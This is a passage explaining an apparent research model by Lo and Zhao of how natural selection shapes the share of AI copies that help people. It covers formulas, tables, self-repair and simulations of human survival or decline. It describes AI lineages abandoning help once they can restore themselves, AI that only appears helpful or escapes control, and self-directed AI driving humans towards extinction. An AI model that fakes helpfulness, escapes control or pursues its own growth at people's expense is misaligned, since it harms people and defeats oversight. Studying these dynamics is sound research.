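In the model, the AI lineage that never helps grows fastest until a failure destroys it. The half-helpful lineage does best overall because it gives up less growth in normal times than a more helpful one would, and still has something left after a failure. This result does not require AI to care about people or to plan ahead.

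When people provide only repairs, the share of helpful activity that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

- f is the share of copies that help. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the share is 0 or 1.
- p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation.
- c is the fraction of its growth that a copy gives up by helping.
- s is how accurately people target their repairs. They restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, and the formula applies when s is above one half.
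- a is how well AI can restore itself, and h is how well people can restore it.

The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second deducts the repairs that self-directed AI gets by mistake, and the third deducts what AI can repair for itself. With p at 5 percent and c at 10 percent, as in the table above, the results are:

| Accuracy of targeting | AI's ability to restore itself, compared with people's | Share that helps people |
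|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 50% |
| 90% | None | 38% |
| 90% | 20% | 14% |
| 90% | 32% or more | None |
| 74% or less | Any | None |

AI would therefore stop helping long before it could manage without people. If the failure rate fell to 2 percent per generation, even perfect targeting would sustain a share of at most 20 percent, so more reliable data centres would weaken the incentive to help.

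These figures are for copies that act independently. If all the copies in a lineage always did the same thing, selection would favour either complete helpfulness or none. At 90 percent accuracy, helpfulness would then disappear once AI's ability to restore itself exceeded about 2.5 percent of people's.

### How the incentive disappears

Selection can make AI less dependent on people. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage can spend resources on its own repair systems instead of on helping people. At 90 percent accuracy in their example, each unit of growth given up to help people brings eight units of restoration after a failure. Once spending on its own repairs brings more than eight units for the same sacrifice of growth, selection favours lineages that stop helping people completely.

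Growth in the number of AI copies can have the same effect. If people can supply only a fixed amount of repair work, each copy gets less of it as the number of copies grows. In the third row of the table, where the share is 14 percent, a 61 percent increase in copies is enough to remove the incentive. The AI in the example would grow by more than that in one normal generation. This limit doesn't apply to software patches, because one patch can restore any number of copies.

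People may also stop targeting their repairs. Checking which AI has been helpful takes effort, and people who don't check benefit from helpful AI anyway. In the model, people who check then have fewer descendants, and targeting dies out. If those who check keep part of the benefit for themselves, targeting can survive, but only if enough people do it from the start. This is the least convincing part of the model as a forecast, because governments can set up tax-funded inspections far faster than human traits evolve. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result.

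### Whether the help would be enough

Selection could favour some help and still leave people with too little to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful activity raises the growth rate of the human population and self-directed activity lowers it, with both effects increasing as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If those effects can grow without limit, people need a helpful share greater than

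D/(G + D)

where G is the good that a unit of helpful activity does and D is the harm that a unit of self-directed activity does. If the two are equal, more than half of AI activity has to help people. With the 14 percent share in the example, people survive only if helping does about six times as much good as self-directed activity does harm. Below the required share, the human population shrinks towards zero, provided AI can outgrow it without human repairs.

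In the model, AI that can't restore itself at all can't drive people to extinction. As the human population declines, people repair less of the AI, so failures destroy more of it and the human population recovers. People and AI can then rise and fall in turn, like Armstrong and McGehee's predators and prey.

Once AI can restore itself, luck may decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, assuming that a larger human population could do more repairs. In 52 percent of them, the helpful share passed the required level within ten human generations, and the human population then kept growing. In one of those runs, five failures in the first human generation held AI back while the human population grew. In a run with only one early failure, AI multiplied too quickly and the human population declined towards zero.

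Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of assumptions, all with AI that depended entirely on people for repairs. The helpful share was large enough in only 2.4 percent of them. Lo and Zhao stress that this figure isn't a probability of survival, because nobody knows realistic values for these quantities.

Regular rewards could improve the odds. When people also gave the AI they favoured extra resources worth 20 percent of its normal growth, the figure rose from 2.4 to 36.4 percent. Selection favours complete helpfulness once (2s − 1) times the reward is at least as large as what an AI gives up by helping. If the accuracy, s, is 90 percent and an AI gives up 10 percent by helping, a reward of 12.5 percent is enough. But the reward has to keep pace with AI's growth, so people could continue it only if they held a substantial share of the world's resources.

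Lo and Zhao find that direct human control can also favour helpful AI but may instead favour AI that only appears helpful or escapes control, and that the effects of control can fade once it ends.

Selection may also work slowly. Some simulations began with mostly helpful AI and then removed the controls and rewards that had favoured helpfulness. The helpful share typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to approach its long-run level. People could use that time to change the incentives, but they might also mistake AI's early helpfulness for a lasting trait.

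The model's most important assumption for the economic argument is that self-directed AI harms people. Lo and Zhao don't derive that harm from competition for land, energy or anything else. If AI that ignored people did them no harm, D would be zero and people could survive without any help from it. If it took the land they live on, D could be very large, and even AI that spent most of its effort helping them might not make up for the loss.
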